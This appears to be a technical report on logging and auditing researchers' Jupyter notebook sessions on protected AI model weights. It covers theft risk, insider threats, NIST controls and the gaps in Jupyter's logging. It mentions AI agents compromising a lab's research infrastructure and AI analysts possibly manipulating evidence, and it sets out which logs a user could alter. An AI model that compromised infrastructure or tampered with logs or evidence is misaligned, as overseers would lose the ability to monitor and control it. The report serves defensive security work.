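# Recording and auditing researchers' live notebook sessions on protected AI models

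## Live access to model checkpoints and how it is recorded

AI laboratories sell the use of their most capable models but keep the weights on their own servers. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights, often with other training state, saved during or after training. Most employees never need to open a checkpoint, but some researchers do because their job is to find out why a model behaves as it does. They often use a notebook, a document of code cells that the researcher runs one at a time, seeing each result immediately (Jupyter is the best-known software of this kind). With a checkpoint open in a notebook, a researcher can read any part of the model, change it and run the model again.

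Security teams can record a live notebook session in varying detail, from a list of file reads to a video of the screen. Laboratories mostly keep secret how much they record. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) mentions detective controls on the company's research environment and says that it deliberately withholds the details. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on general security advice and on what hospitals, call centres and other workplaces have learned from recording their staff.

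The weights need this attention because whoever holds them can run the model. A laboratory normally offers a model through an API, which takes in a customer's text, runs the model on the laboratory's machines and sends back the answer. The laboratory can therefore watch the requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. OpenAI told a US government agency that it offered an early model through an API partly because it could then adjust access if the model turned out to have harmful uses, which it could not do after releasing the weights.

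None of this applies to a thief who runs a stolen copy elsewhere. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) ask Nevo, a security researcher at the American research organisation RAND, about this situation. Nevo answers that monitoring the API no longer matters, and that a thief can remove the model's trained refusals with a little more training. Theft is also tempting because running a model costs far less than training one. Nevo's figures, which are old and cover older models, are estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

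Model weights have leaked before. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish recount that Meta's LLaMA appeared on 4chan a week after it was announced, while Meta was still gradually releasing it to researchers and partners. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral also leaked, reportedly through an employee of another firm to which Mistral had given access.

### An ordinary session

A hypothetical laboratory has a model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, so a checkpoint takes up one terabyte. A researcher there notices that this week's checkpoint writes worse summaries than last week's, although training went smoothly, and opens a notebook to find out why.

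Her first cell loads the checkpoint from central storage onto a server with enough AI chips to hold it. The notebook kernel, the process that executes her code and holds its data in memory, can then access the whole model. Her second cell runs the model on twenty documents and reproduces the bad summaries. The model passes text through a stack of layers, and a layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. She adds a few lines to capture the activations of every tenth layer, then plots their sizes. They look ordinary at layers 10, 20 and 30 but are several times too large at layer 40.

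She prints a few of layer 40's weights and compares them with the stored checkpoint. They differ, so the checkpoint is fine and the fault is in the loading. To find where the wrong weights came from, she compares them with every other layer, which means reading the whole terabyte again, and finds that they belong to layer 4. A colleague had typed 4 instead of 40 in the table that the loading code uses to match stored weights to layers.

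She corrects the table and runs the cells again, and the activations and summaries return to normal. She keeps one plot and a 64-megabyte file of layer 40's activations for a single long document (2,000 tokens with 16,000 values each). The notebook she saves shows the corrected table and the plot, but none of the forty-odd cells she ran and overwrote along the way.

Nobody could have specified that afternoon's work in advance. When she opened the notebook, she did not know that layer 40 mattered or that she would have to compare it with all the others. A security reviewer who had to approve the work beforehand could only have approved running arbitrary code against the whole model. OpenAI's account of its research infrastructure acknowledges the same difficulty, noting that experiments are diverse and change quickly and that researchers need enough access to be productive. OpenAI sometimes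 allows exceptions to its controls and compensates with other safeguards.

Narrower access would be safer but useless for some work. Volkov and colleagues argue that outside auditors who can only send text in and read text out find harmful inputs unreliably and get a limited view of what the model can do. They consider interpretability work, the study of a model's internals, almost impossible without gradients, which show how a small change inside the model would alter its output. Their paper is an opinion piece and leaves the costs of its proposed remedy (secure reading rooms and locked-down laptops) to later work. The example still supports their main point, because the researcher could not have traced the problem to a mistyped digit in the loading code from text inputs and outputs alone.

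The access the researcher needed for her comparison is also enough to copy the model. The comparison read every weight in the checkpoint, and code that can read a weight can generally save it elsewhere.

### RAND's advice

Much of the current thinking on this problem goes back to RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which draws on interviews with about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND observes that popular debugging and interpretability software gives users full access to the weights. Its general advice includes keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of access-controlled, monitored systems and reducing the number of people who have access.

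Centralising checkpoints comes first because a laboratory cannot monitor a copy it has lost track of. If a researcher copies a checkpoint to a spare server for convenience, the main system records the copying but nothing done with the copy afterwards. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on protecting AI models, says in the talk *Security* that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expects laboratories to scale that back.

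One reason to reduce the number of people with access to the weights is that each additional person raises the chance of a leak. If each of *n* people independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 33 per cent for 20 people, 64 per cent for 50 and 87 per cent for 100. Nevo gives the figure for 50 people as "almost two-thirds" in the interview by Rodriguez and Harris.

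The 2 per cent is Nevo's illustration, however, and nobody has measured it. He considers it generous, because he doubts that any chief executive has fifty employees who deserve even that much confidence. Someone who put the risk at one in a thousand per person would get about 5 per cent for the same fifty people, and would feel much less urgency. RAND's experts were similarly divided. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

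RAND also tries to make the choice easier by proposing more restricted forms of access. A laboratory could let researchers use only functions that its security team has certified as hard to misuse for copying the model. It could have them work in a sealed room on a computer with no outside connections. Or it could let them run any code on a server that limits how much data comes out. This last option would suit the session above best, because only a plot and 64 megabytes of activations need to leave the server.

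The limits need care, and RAND's examples do not fit a one-terabyte model. One example caps total output at less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year, or 10 gigabytes. Another allows each researcher 1 gigabyte a month, with at most 50 accounts, which adds up to 600 gigabytes a year. Either would stop one person from taking the whole model in an afternoon, since a full copy at 1 gigabyte a month would take more than eighty years. RAND warns that thieves may settle for much less than a full copy, and advises laboratories to assume that the weights' effective size is at most a tenth of their actual size.

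Output limits of this kind do little to protect small model artifacts, which are valuable pieces of a model or its recipe that are much smaller than a checkpoint, such as a table of training settings. Thiergart considers such secrets much harder to secure than weights because they can be just a couple of lines of code.

RAND's 2024 report relies on expert judgement about a fast-moving field, and RAND expected some of the AI-specific recommendations to change. The two pieces of general advice have remained more useful than most because neither depends on what the models can do.

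### Logs, recordings and access controls

Suppose a colleague of the researcher, with the same permissions, copies the checkpoint to a storage account outside the laboratory. An audit log, which is a time-stamped list of events, will show that his account read one terabyte at 14:05 and, if the log covers the network, that there was a large outgoing transfer at 14:20. A session recording captures the whole session as keystrokes, terminal text or screen video, so an investigator can replay it to watch him type the command and see what he was doing in the minutes before. An access control would have blocked the transfer and kept the weights in the laboratory.

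Only the control prevents anything by itself. A log or recording can help stop a theft only if a person or program reads it while the theft is happening. Copying one terabyte over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes. For comparison, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's AI models during training and testing. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 more minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the activity. A response that took this long would come too late to stop the one-terabyte transfer. The same document distinguishes monitoring, which detects bad behaviour and allows a response, from security measures, which limit what a system can reach.

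Laboratories need records as well as preventive controls, mainly because controls have to let legitimate work through. The researcher's comparison of layers and the first half of her colleague's theft both read the entire checkpoint, so a rule about reading weights would treat both the same way. Blocking such reads would have blocked the debugging, so a laboratory that allows them needs another way to find out which were legitimate.

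### Who might misuse a session

An insider is a person or AI agent with authorised access who could misuse it. A malicious insider, like the colleague in the example, intends to misuse it, but may have started out loyal. In Nevo's account to Rodriguez and Harris, a capable recruiter rarely makes a blunt offer of money. He tells an employee who believes AI should be open that the weights will go to people who share that belief, or tells one who worries about secrecy that a journalist needs to see what the model can do. He asks for small favours first and later uses them as leverage. Other recruiters threaten the employee's family. A clean history and sincere motives are therefore weaker evidence that an employee is safe than the security team would like. A malicious insider may also know that the laboratory is recording him and adjust his behaviour.

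Careless insiders intend no harm. For example, a researcher might copy a checkpoint to a spare server and forget about it. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to such insiders' mistakes and poor security habits. Because they don't try to hide their actions, even a plain log may well show what they did, provided that someone checks it.

The remaining case is a stolen employee account. The thief is an outsider, but every line of the audit log shows the employee's name, so an investigator who trusts the log will question the wrong person. A recording can help, because the intruder may work in ways the employee never does. OpenAI lists compromised employee accounts among the risks behind its rules on access to weights, which require several people to approve a request and set a time limit on the permission.

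AI agents now do a good deal of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The figure covers coding agents throughout that organisation, including those used by people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so it does not measure how often agents open protected checkpoints. But the tasks are similar to the one in the example. OpenAI's staff report that agents are especially good at troubleshooting research infrastructure, and one team has stopped holding help sessions for researchers with broken experiments. Agents still need steering. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A record of such a session will mix the actions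 of a person and a program, often under one account, and telling them apart is a separate problem.

Thiergart urges laboratories to treat their models as a new type of insider threat, which may act at a scale and with an autonomy that existing insider programmes have never dealt with. This was largely a forecast in May 2025. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service where its training code ran, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions.

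### What a record is for

A laboratory may record sessions for four purposes, and RAND's recommendations touch on all of them: detection, investigation, deterrence and proof of compliance. Software looks for anomalies, such as a jump in the volume of data leaving a system or an unusually long connection. After a breach, the security team goes through the logs to find the flaw and close it. RAND also wants employees to know, as a deterrent, that the laboratory monitors their work with the weights. It refers laboratories to outside security standards, including one that the US government applies to contractors who handle sensitive information, and records provide proof that a laboratory has met them.

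A setup that serves one of these uses can fail another. Detection requires someone to read the records within minutes, but a few well-chosen events can be enough. Investigators may not start for months and will want far more detail, including about sessions that looked innocent at the time. Deterrence depends on what staff believe about the recording, so it might work even if nobody reviews the sessions, as long as staff don't know that. RAND gives no measurements of how much awareness of monitoring deters employees.

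Proving compliance is the use of these records least related to catching anyone. In a security document for OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI promises continuous oversight of all personnel with access to its models. A government that wanted to check this promise would have to ask for the records. They would show whether the oversight took place, but that alone would not establish how good it was at spotting theft.

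## Deciding what the record must show

Before choosing recording software, a security team has to write down what the records must show. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair because a session can't be recorded after it has ended. An investigator looking into a suspicious notebook session will mostly want to know who acted, which checkpoint they acted on, what code ran, what that code read, what left the protected environment, and whether to trust the record.

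### The example laboratory

The rest of this report assumes fixed numbers for the hypothetical laboratory, chosen for easy arithmetic. It has 200 researchers with access to protected checkpoints. Each holds two three-hour notebook sessions per working day, 250 days a year, for a total of 100,000 sessions and 300,000 hours a year. Its newest model has a trillion parameters (another word for weights) stored at two bytes each, so one checkpoint is 2 terabytes. That is twice the size of the one in the debugging example, and copying it over the same 10-gigabit connection would take about 27 minutes. A real laboratory might give far fewer people this access, as some of RAND's experts recommended, and the total sessions and hours would shrink in proportion.

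If every session at this laboratory produced one 64-megabyte file of activations, like the researcher's, ordinary work would move 6.4 terabytes off the protected servers each year, more than three times the size of the checkpoint. One of RAND's example limits, 1 per cent of the weights' size per year, would allow 20 gigabytes, which the staff would use up on the first working day. The laboratory's total output is therefore a poor guide to theft. A more useful record would show a running total for each person (about 32 gigabytes a year for an ordinary researcher) and the size and destination of every large transfer.

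### Six questions about a session

An account name shows who acted only if nobody shares the account or has stolen it. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests comparing computer logs with records of physical access, such as door records. The comparison would show whether an employee was in the building when her account opened a checkpoint, but it doesn't help with staff who work from home or with AI agents. An agent needs its own identity, linked to the person who started it, or the log will attribute its actions to that person.

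File names are weak evidence of which checkpoint someone opened, since people copy and rename files. A cryptographic hash is better evidence because it is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file's contents, so renaming the file doesn't change it. But a hash identifies only the stored file, which may differ from the model in memory. In the debugging example, the log would have shown the right checkpoint while the notebook kernel held a model with layer 4's weights in layer 40.

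The saved notebook is also a poor record of what code ran, since it omits overwritten cells. An investigator would need the full text of every cell as the researcher ran it, in order, with the time of each run. An entry showing only that the researcher's account started Python would be nearly useless.

To work out which models a thief may have, investigators need a record of what the code read, though this record will not distinguish the debugging session from the colleague's theft.

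Of the four uses of the records, deterrence needs the least detail, since staff only have to expect that someone could trace an action to them. For US government systems, NIST specifies a notice before login warning users that the operator may monitor and record them. The rule covers human users only, so an AI agent that logs in through a program would get no warning. For the other three uses, a reasonable minimum might look like this:

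| | Detection | Investigation | Proof of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Account name | Person or agent behind the account | Person with a valid approval |
| Which checkpoint | Whether it is a protected one | Exact version | The one named in the approval |
| What code ran | Usually unnecessary | Full text of every executed cell | Unnecessary |
| What the code read | Volume | Files, volume and times | Unnecessary |
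| What left | Volume and destination, within minutes | Contents, or a hash of them | Totals, if a limit applies |
| Whether to trust the record | Alert when logging stops | Evidence that nobody altered it | An independent test |

Logs kept for investigation will take up most of the storage. US federal agencies now have to plan for both detection and investigation. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA built its August 2026 logging guidance around whether an agency can use its logs to detect an attack and to reconstruct it afterwards.

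### NIST's logging controls

NIST's catalogue consists of numbered controls with blanks for each organisation to fill in. Under AU-2 and AU-12, an organisation chooses which events to log, explains why that choice will support later investigations, and generates the records. AU-3 requires each record to establish the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any people, processes or files involved. For the colleague's theft, such a record might show a successful read of a named checkpoint at 14:05, from his notebook server and under his account, but it would not show the code he ran.

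A separate control, AU-14 on session audit, covers the content of a session. It requires the ability to record, view, hear or log what a user does, and its examples include keystrokes and file transfers. Each organisation decides who may do this and in what circumstances. The example laboratory could allow two named investigators to record any session in which a notebook kernel loads a protected checkpoint.

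NIST's guidance describes a narrower use. Because session auditing can slow systems down, organisations activate it in well-defined situations, such as when they suspect a specific person. If the example laboratory had two researchers under suspicion throughout the year, it would record 1,000 of its 100,000 sessions. But the theft itself may be the first reason to suspect a trusted employee, and recording his later sessions would not show how he did it. Another provision, under AU-12, lets authorised staff extend logging within minutes or hours. Even a delay of a few minutes would miss the start of a 27-minute transfer, including the cell that launched it.

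Recording every session avoids this gap but uses more computing time and intrudes more on privacy. The guidance on AU-14 warns about both and tells organisations to consult lawyers and privacy officials first. It gives no figure for the slowdown, so a laboratory would have to measure it on its own servers. The control seems meant mainly for sensitive systems. myctrl.tools' *AU-14 Session Audit*, an unofficial listing, shows it at the US Defense Department's impact levels 5 and 6, which cover sensitive and classified government data in the cloud, but gives no values for the control's blanks.

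The guidance on AU-2 takes a similar approach to file access. It suggests that an organisation might build the ability to log every file access but use it only in specific circumstances, because of the load on the system. That is sensible for most files, but a single read of a checkpoint can be the first step in stealing it. The example laboratory could log every read on the few servers that store checkpoints and log less elsewhere. Following RAND's advice to keep all copies in a small number of places would also make this logging more manageable.

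Another control, AC-6(9), requires organisations to log the use of privileged functions, partly to reduce insider risk. The catalogue's examples of such functions are mostly administrators' tasks, such as creating accounts, managing encryption keys and altering security measures. A researcher who loads a checkpoint does none of these, so a laboratory could comply with AC-6(9) and log nothing about her session, unless it added opening a protected checkpoint to its own list of privileged functions.

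Several controls help make the record trustworthy. NIST wants organisations to protect logs from unauthorised changes and deletion, and to alert staff when logging fails. The people who administer access controls should not also administer the audit functions. A stricter option is to store the logs on a physically separate system, so that an intruder who takes over the first system doesn't automatically get the logs too. This is a practical concern because agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026, and investigators could not rely on logs that such agents were able to edit.

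Cryptographic signatures also help, because they let a reviewer detect later changes to the record. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of the company's safety and security goals, reports that Anthropic now signs all its internal token traffic as part of checking that outputs come from the right model weights. The signing has already caught one harmless and extremely rare glitch. Signing a session log would give similar protection against tampering, but it could not show that the log was complete when it was signed.

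### Guidance for supercomputing centres

A laboratory's servers resemble a scientific supercomputer more than an office network. NIST's draft *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025) adapts the general catalogue of security controls to such machines. It divides them into a management zone for administrators, an access zone where users log in, a storage zone for data and a computing zone where users' programs run. The draft warns that a program running on many processors at once can log the same event repeatedly, and that the volume may slow the whole machine. It therefore assigns the most detailed logging to the management zone, followed by the access, storage and computing zones in that order.

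For weight theft, this ranking is nearly backwards. The checkpoint sits in the storage zone, and the notebook kernel that reads it runs in the computing zone. The ranking makes more sense for an ordinary research centre, where the worst intruder is one with administrator powers. NIST also says, in discussing backups, that intermediate results on these machines often have little innate value. But a checkpoint saved during training is an intermediate result, and it may be the laboratory's most valuable file. The draft's logging section gives extra guidance on six controls, but none on session audit.

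Guo, Licata and colleagues published the final overlay in May 2026. They name safeguarding AI models as one reason to secure these machines, and describe the overlay as a foundation for organisations to customise. A laboratory should customise it to give top priority to its checkpoint storage and notebook servers.

The draft's ranking follows federal logging guidance that the White House budget office has since revised. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) cites a finding by GAO, the US congressional watchdog, that agencies had struggled to meet the logging requirements, partly because of staff shortages and technical problems with logging. The agencies' experience is a reason to start with requirements that the security team has enough people to meet, although private laboratories may have more money and better engineers.

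### Security levels and the EU code

RAND's 2024 report also introduced five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which rank a laboratory by the attackers it could probably stop. SL1 covers amateurs, and SL3 covers insiders and criminal gangs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the highest level as security that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions.

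Their first revision concentrates on requirements that a laboratory must plan years ahead, such as building facilities and buying hardware. The task force that Thiergart co-leads wants American laboratories to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. A laboratory that wants this option should probably check early that its new servers can record sessions, since adding the capability later might take longer than that.

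The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice deals with insiders more directly. It requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity" over a model's entire lifecycle, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that the appropriate measures depend on a "Security Goal" specified for the model, and include protecting unreleased parameters and guarding against insider threats.

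The wording closest to session recording appears in *Safety Security Framework* (2025), an example company policy that the evaluation organisation METR drew mainly from the Code. It includes "limiting unmonitored internal access to model weights", except for models weaker than one that anyone can already download. This leaves open what counts as monitored, so a laboratory could say it monitors access whether it logs only the opening of a checkpoint or records every keystroke.

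The Code's standard may rise, because under its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art". If several laboratories begin to record and analyse all access to their weights, another signatory will find it harder to argue that a list of logins is enough.

### What laboratories have said

OpenAI promises oversight of its staff but withholds the details. Anthropic has published a goal that comes close to recording sessions. Its earlier 2025 standard for ASL-3 protections, which it applies to its most powerful models, put "sophisticated" insiders out of scope, meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. All 200 researchers at the example laboratory would fall into that group.

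In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. The policy's main text does not mention the exclusion, but it does cover malicious insiders at a later threshold, when AI can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that developers at that point should make a strong argument that even malicious employees with maximal access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The restrictions would also apply to the chief executive. However, this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally.

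Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold is to centralise logs of all critical AI-development activities and have AI analyse them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. Its roadmap, with goals as of 19 October 2026, sets a target date of 1 January 2027 for moving toward this "eyes on everything" state.

The public version of the goal is too general to compare with the six questions. It does not define critical activities or specify whether the records will include the code that researchers run in notebooks. Anthropic redacts parts of the roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, so the internal version may be more specific. The phrase "moving toward" also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company has met the goal. The policy describes roadmap goals as public targets and "not hard commitments", and Anthropic's progress on them has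 been mixed. It finished a project on testing its safeguards ahead of schedule, but in May it postponed the first phase of its experimental security research from 15 May to 30 September.

Outsiders may learn more from the Risk Reports, which Anthropic plans to publish every three to six months. At the automated-research threshold, these are to include the status of the logging effort and noteworthy findings from it, and at least one external party is to review the reports. According to the policy, AI systems may by then be doing much of the analysis behind risk assessments and might manipulate the evidence. A laboratory that has AI analyse its session records should therefore give the AI read-only access to the originals.

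## What notebook servers log and what they miss

An investigator needs the full text of every cell a researcher ran, but a standard Jupyter installation does not log it. To see what it does log, suppose the researcher from the debugging example runs the cell that prints a few of layer 40's weights. The cell's text passes from her browser through two other programs to the notebook kernel, and the printed numbers come back the same way.

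### From login to printed output

The example laboratory uses JupyterHub, which logs users in and starts a separate Jupyter notebook server for each. According to the forum thread *How to collect a user login history log*, JupyterHub's own log includes logins and the start and stop of each user's server. JupyterHub's *Event logging and telemetry* also describes structured records, which are easier for software to search but which JupyterHub writes only after an administrator chooses a destination for them. The documentation lists one type of event, an action on a user's server, and each record names the action (start or stop), the user and the server. The documentation warns that this is "not a complete record". For example, if the machine running a server fails, an investigator will find a start with no matching stop.

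Once the researcher has logged in, JupyterHub's proxy forwards her browser's requests to her notebook server, which writes one line about each. An administrator posted real examples in the forum thread *Audit user activity*. In the same format, the line for connecting to her notebook kernel would look roughly like this:

```
[I 2026-10-06 14:02:29.471 SingleUserLabApp log:186] 101 GET /user/researcher/api/kernels/81daf51c/channels (researcher@10.0.0.12) 2.29ms
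```

The line gives the time, a status code, the address the browser requested, the user's name and network address, and how long the server took to respond. The string "81daf51c" identifies the notebook kernel. Status code 101 means the browser and server have switched from separate requests to a lasting connection called a WebSocket.

Jupyter's default server log can show that a researcher's notebook connected to its kernel, but not what code she ran. All of the kernel's message channels share one WebSocket, according to the documentation that Debian, a version of Linux, distributes with Jupyter's server. Once the WebSocket is open, cells and results travel through it without new web requests, so a session with forty cells can produce the same single line as one with four hundred. The log also fills with unrelated requests. In one administrator's examples, the browser fetched usage figures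 twice within about five seconds. At that rate, a three-hour session would add about 2,160 lines that reveal nothing about the work.

When a researcher runs a notebook cell, the browser puts the cell's code into a message called an execute_request. Jupyter's messaging specification defines the message as a header with a message ID, session ID, user name and date, followed by the code and a few settings. The notebook server relays the message to the kernel and doesn't log the code.

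When it runs a cell, the notebook kernel sends a busy status, broadcasts the code to every connected program, executes it, broadcasts the printed output and sends an idle status. It also sends a reply showing whether the code succeeded. These messages contain most of what an investigator would want to know about the cell. They can also help distinguish a person from an AI agent working in the same notebook, because each connected program has its own session ID. The user name in the message header is less useful because the sending program fills it in, so an investigator would do better to match the session to a JupyterHub login. By default, however, the main lasting record of these messages is whatever remains in the notebook when the researcher saves it.

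Administrators can turn on more records through Jupyter's event system, which lets Jupyter programs record structured data about what they are doing. The source code of Jupyter Server 2.15, as distributed by Debian, has three families of events, covering files, connections to a remote gateway and actions on notebook kernels. *Make kernel_id as a conditional optional field*, a discussion among Jupyter's developers, includes the format for kernel events, which covers starting, interrupting, restarting and shutting down a kernel but has no field for code. The file events would not show the researcher loading her checkpoint either, because her code reads it directly from storage rather than through the notebook server's file browser.

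### Administrators who needed a code log

In *Logging all notebook activity sent to the kernel*, Elgridly (2017) asked whether Jupyter had a setting to log every message sent to the notebook kernel. He was setting up Jupyter for users of federal data, and auditors wanted to know what people were doing. Thomas Kluyver, answering for the project, replied that "There isn't a config option for it" and suggested adding a little logging code to the notebook server, which Elgridly planned to do. When someone asked three years later how he had solved the problem, he said his team had satisfied the auditors by monitoring the network and alerting on large outgoing transfers. At the example laboratory, the same monitoring would probably catch a colleague copying a 2-terabyte checkpoint, but it would not record his code.

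Page-Wood (2018), in *Logging notebook activity (redux)*, had to record everything that users did on their notebook servers. Someone replied that the payments company Adyen had modified its copy of Jupyter's messaging library to link the code people entered to the files this code created and opened. The same link would help a laboratory trace a read of a particular checkpoint to a line of code. But Adyen had to build this feature, and the person who replied didn't know whether the company had published the modification.

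Later threads were similar. In *Audit user activity*, from 2023, an administrator's security team was worried that it couldn't see what users ran. Someone suggested more verbose logging but doubted that it would include commands. The administrator who started *Implementing Audit Logging?* had searched earlier posts and found no solution for JupyterHub. In *Auditing in jupyterhub*, another administrator had tried Jupyter's telemetry and found it too high-level. He received general ideas and, when he asked for instructions, a link to a guide to drone flight logs.

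Forum replies come from volunteers, who may not know of every tool. On this point, though, the published event formats agree with them.

### Where to capture the code

A laboratory that wants to record the code therefore has to add its own logging, which it can do at several points along the cell's path. However, much of this path runs under the researcher's own account. *Jupyter as Common Technology Platform for Interactive HPC Services* (2018) describes the notebook server as normally running in the context of a given user, able to open arbitrary files and run arbitrary code. A participant in *Audit user activity* concluded that a log written by that server would be unsuitable for auditing, because the user could change the program that writes it. This is a much greater problem with malicious insiders than with careless ones.

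A logging proxy on a separate machine avoids this problem. The security team runs it between the researcher and her notebook kernel, and it records each execute_request before passing it on. The proxy must sit where it can read the messages. Monitoring the laboratory's network would not be enough, because Jupyter's encrypted WebSocket traffic is difficult for even advanced network monitors to inspect (Cao, 2024, *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy*). Cao claims to give the first systematic account of threats to Jupyter, including ransomware, data theft and misconfigured servers, and proposes an auditing design because defenders can currently see so little.

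The proxy also has to be the only route to the notebook kernels and handle every type of message that carries code. For example, Jupyter's specification allows a debugger to submit cells on a separate channel. But the proxy should not store every message. When a researcher requests code completion, the browser sends her half-written cell to the kernel, so storing everything would also record code she typed but never ran. Someone has to decide which messages to record and revisit that decision whenever the specification changes.

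Kluyver's other suggestion was to connect a second program to the notebook kernel and save its broadcasts. This needs no change to the notebook server, but the program must detect each new kernel as it starts (Jupyter's event system could notify it), and the saved record is reliable only if the kernel broadcasts faithfully.

Modifying the notebook kernel can give the most detail. Macke, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Grained Lineage for Safer Notebook Interactions*, built a kernel that uses Python's tracing feature to follow a cell line by line and work out which variables depend on which. They wanted to warn users about mistakes, and they call their analysis "best-effort", with no guarantee that it catches everything. A laboratory would also have to modify every kernel it allows. In 2018, the Jupyter project already listed 104 kernels for around 60 programming languages.

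A browser extension can record things that never reach the notebook kernel, such as the deletion of a cell. IPython, the usual Python notebook kernel, keeps a history of the code it has run in a small database among the user's own files. This history needs no setup, but Jupyter's specification has the kernel return only a session number, a line number and the text for each entry, so it doesn't show when a cell ran. The history also omits any request that its sender marks as not for storage.

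| Method | What it records | Could the researcher alter it? | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupyter's event system | Starts, stops and file operations, but no code | Yes, while the records are on her server | Low |
| Browser extension | Cell text, edits, deletions and errors | Yes | Changes to Jupyter's interface can break it |
| Code added to the notebook server | Text of each cell sent through that server | Yes | Staff must check it at each update |
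| Logging proxy on a separate machine | Text and output of each cell sent through it | No, if she has no access to the machine | High, since every session depends on it |
| Modified notebook kernel | Cell text and, with tracing, individual lines | Yes | A separate version for each language |
| IPython history | Text and order of most cells | Yes | Almost none |

For the example laboratory, the proxy is probably worth maintaining, with the IPython history as a low-effort check on it. Investigators would have reason to look more closely at a cell that appears in only one of the two records.

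Even the proxy can't establish who typed a cell. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025), a study of bugs and vulnerabilities, found no security flaws in notebook documents themselves but several in the software that serves them. One flaw from 2024 allowed a malicious notebook to run an attacker's script in the browser of anyone who opened it. The script could then send commands to the notebook kernel under the victim's name. The study also found that developers had sometimes deliberately relaxed security controls to make Jupyter easier to run, in one case by suppressing warnings about missing encryption. NVIDIA's *Evaluating the Security of Jupyter Environments* describes jupysec, a standalone tool that checks an installation against nearly 100 security rules. It examines settings rather than what users have run, so it complements a code log but can't replace one.

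### Managed platforms and AI agents

Some commercial platforms already offer the setting that Elgridly wanted. Databricks' *Enable verbose audit logs* describes an option that records the text of each notebook cell, with the notebook's ID, the execution time and whether the cell succeeded. It covers cells that a person runs and cells that run in a scheduled job. With the option on, a sample query in Microsoft's *Audit log system table reference* lists the latest commands with the time and the user's e-mail address.

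The option is off by default. Only a workspace administrator can change it, and the platform logs each change, so an investigator could tell when recording stopped. The field for a command's result is always empty. If the researcher ran her cell on this platform, the log would show that she printed some of layer 40's weights but not the numbers she saw. This leaves a gap in the evidence, but it also keeps the log free of model data and passwords that appear in a cell's output.

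A laboratory with its own AI chips may not want to put its checkpoints on someone else's platform, but Databricks' option still shows that recording cell text can be an ordinary feature. These descriptions come from the suppliers, not from independent tests of whether the logs miss anything.

AI agents often reach a notebook through a separate program, such as Jupyter MCP Server, which Datalayer's *Audit* covers. The server keeps no audit record unless its operator supplies software, called a sink, to receive one. It then reports to the sink before and after every tool call (an action the agent requests), and can also report the cells that run. If a person and an agent share a notebook kernel, comparing the sink's record with a proxy's log of every cell the kernel runs could show which cells came from the agent.

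Datalayer's server does not start if the audit sink cannot load. If the sink fails later, the agent's call still goes ahead and the server writes an error to its own log, because Datalayer doesn't want an auditing fault to cause an outage. Datalayer advises operators to set an alert for this error, which is the only sign that the record is incomplete.

For protected checkpoints, a laboratory might instead refuse to run any cell that it can't log. Logging faults would then cause no missing records, but an hour-long fault during the working day could keep all 200 researchers and their agents waiting. A compromise would be to block unlogged cells only on servers that can open the newest checkpoint.

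### The saved notebook as evidence

A manager who opens a suspect's notebook after an incident may not see everything that was run, because the file can be edited and doesn't keep deleted or overwritten cells. Siddik, Li and Bezemer (2025) reviewed 146 studies in *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook*. They explain that the number beside each cell shows only its most recent run, and cite a finding that about 36 per cent of notebooks on GitHub had not been run in order from top to bottom.

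An auditor can use the execution numbers in a saved notebook to detect missing runs. The kernel adds one to its counter for each run that it stores in its history. If a saved notebook has 18 cells and the highest number is 61, at least 43 runs are missing from the file. The file doesn't show what those runs were, and the counter resets when the kernel restarts.

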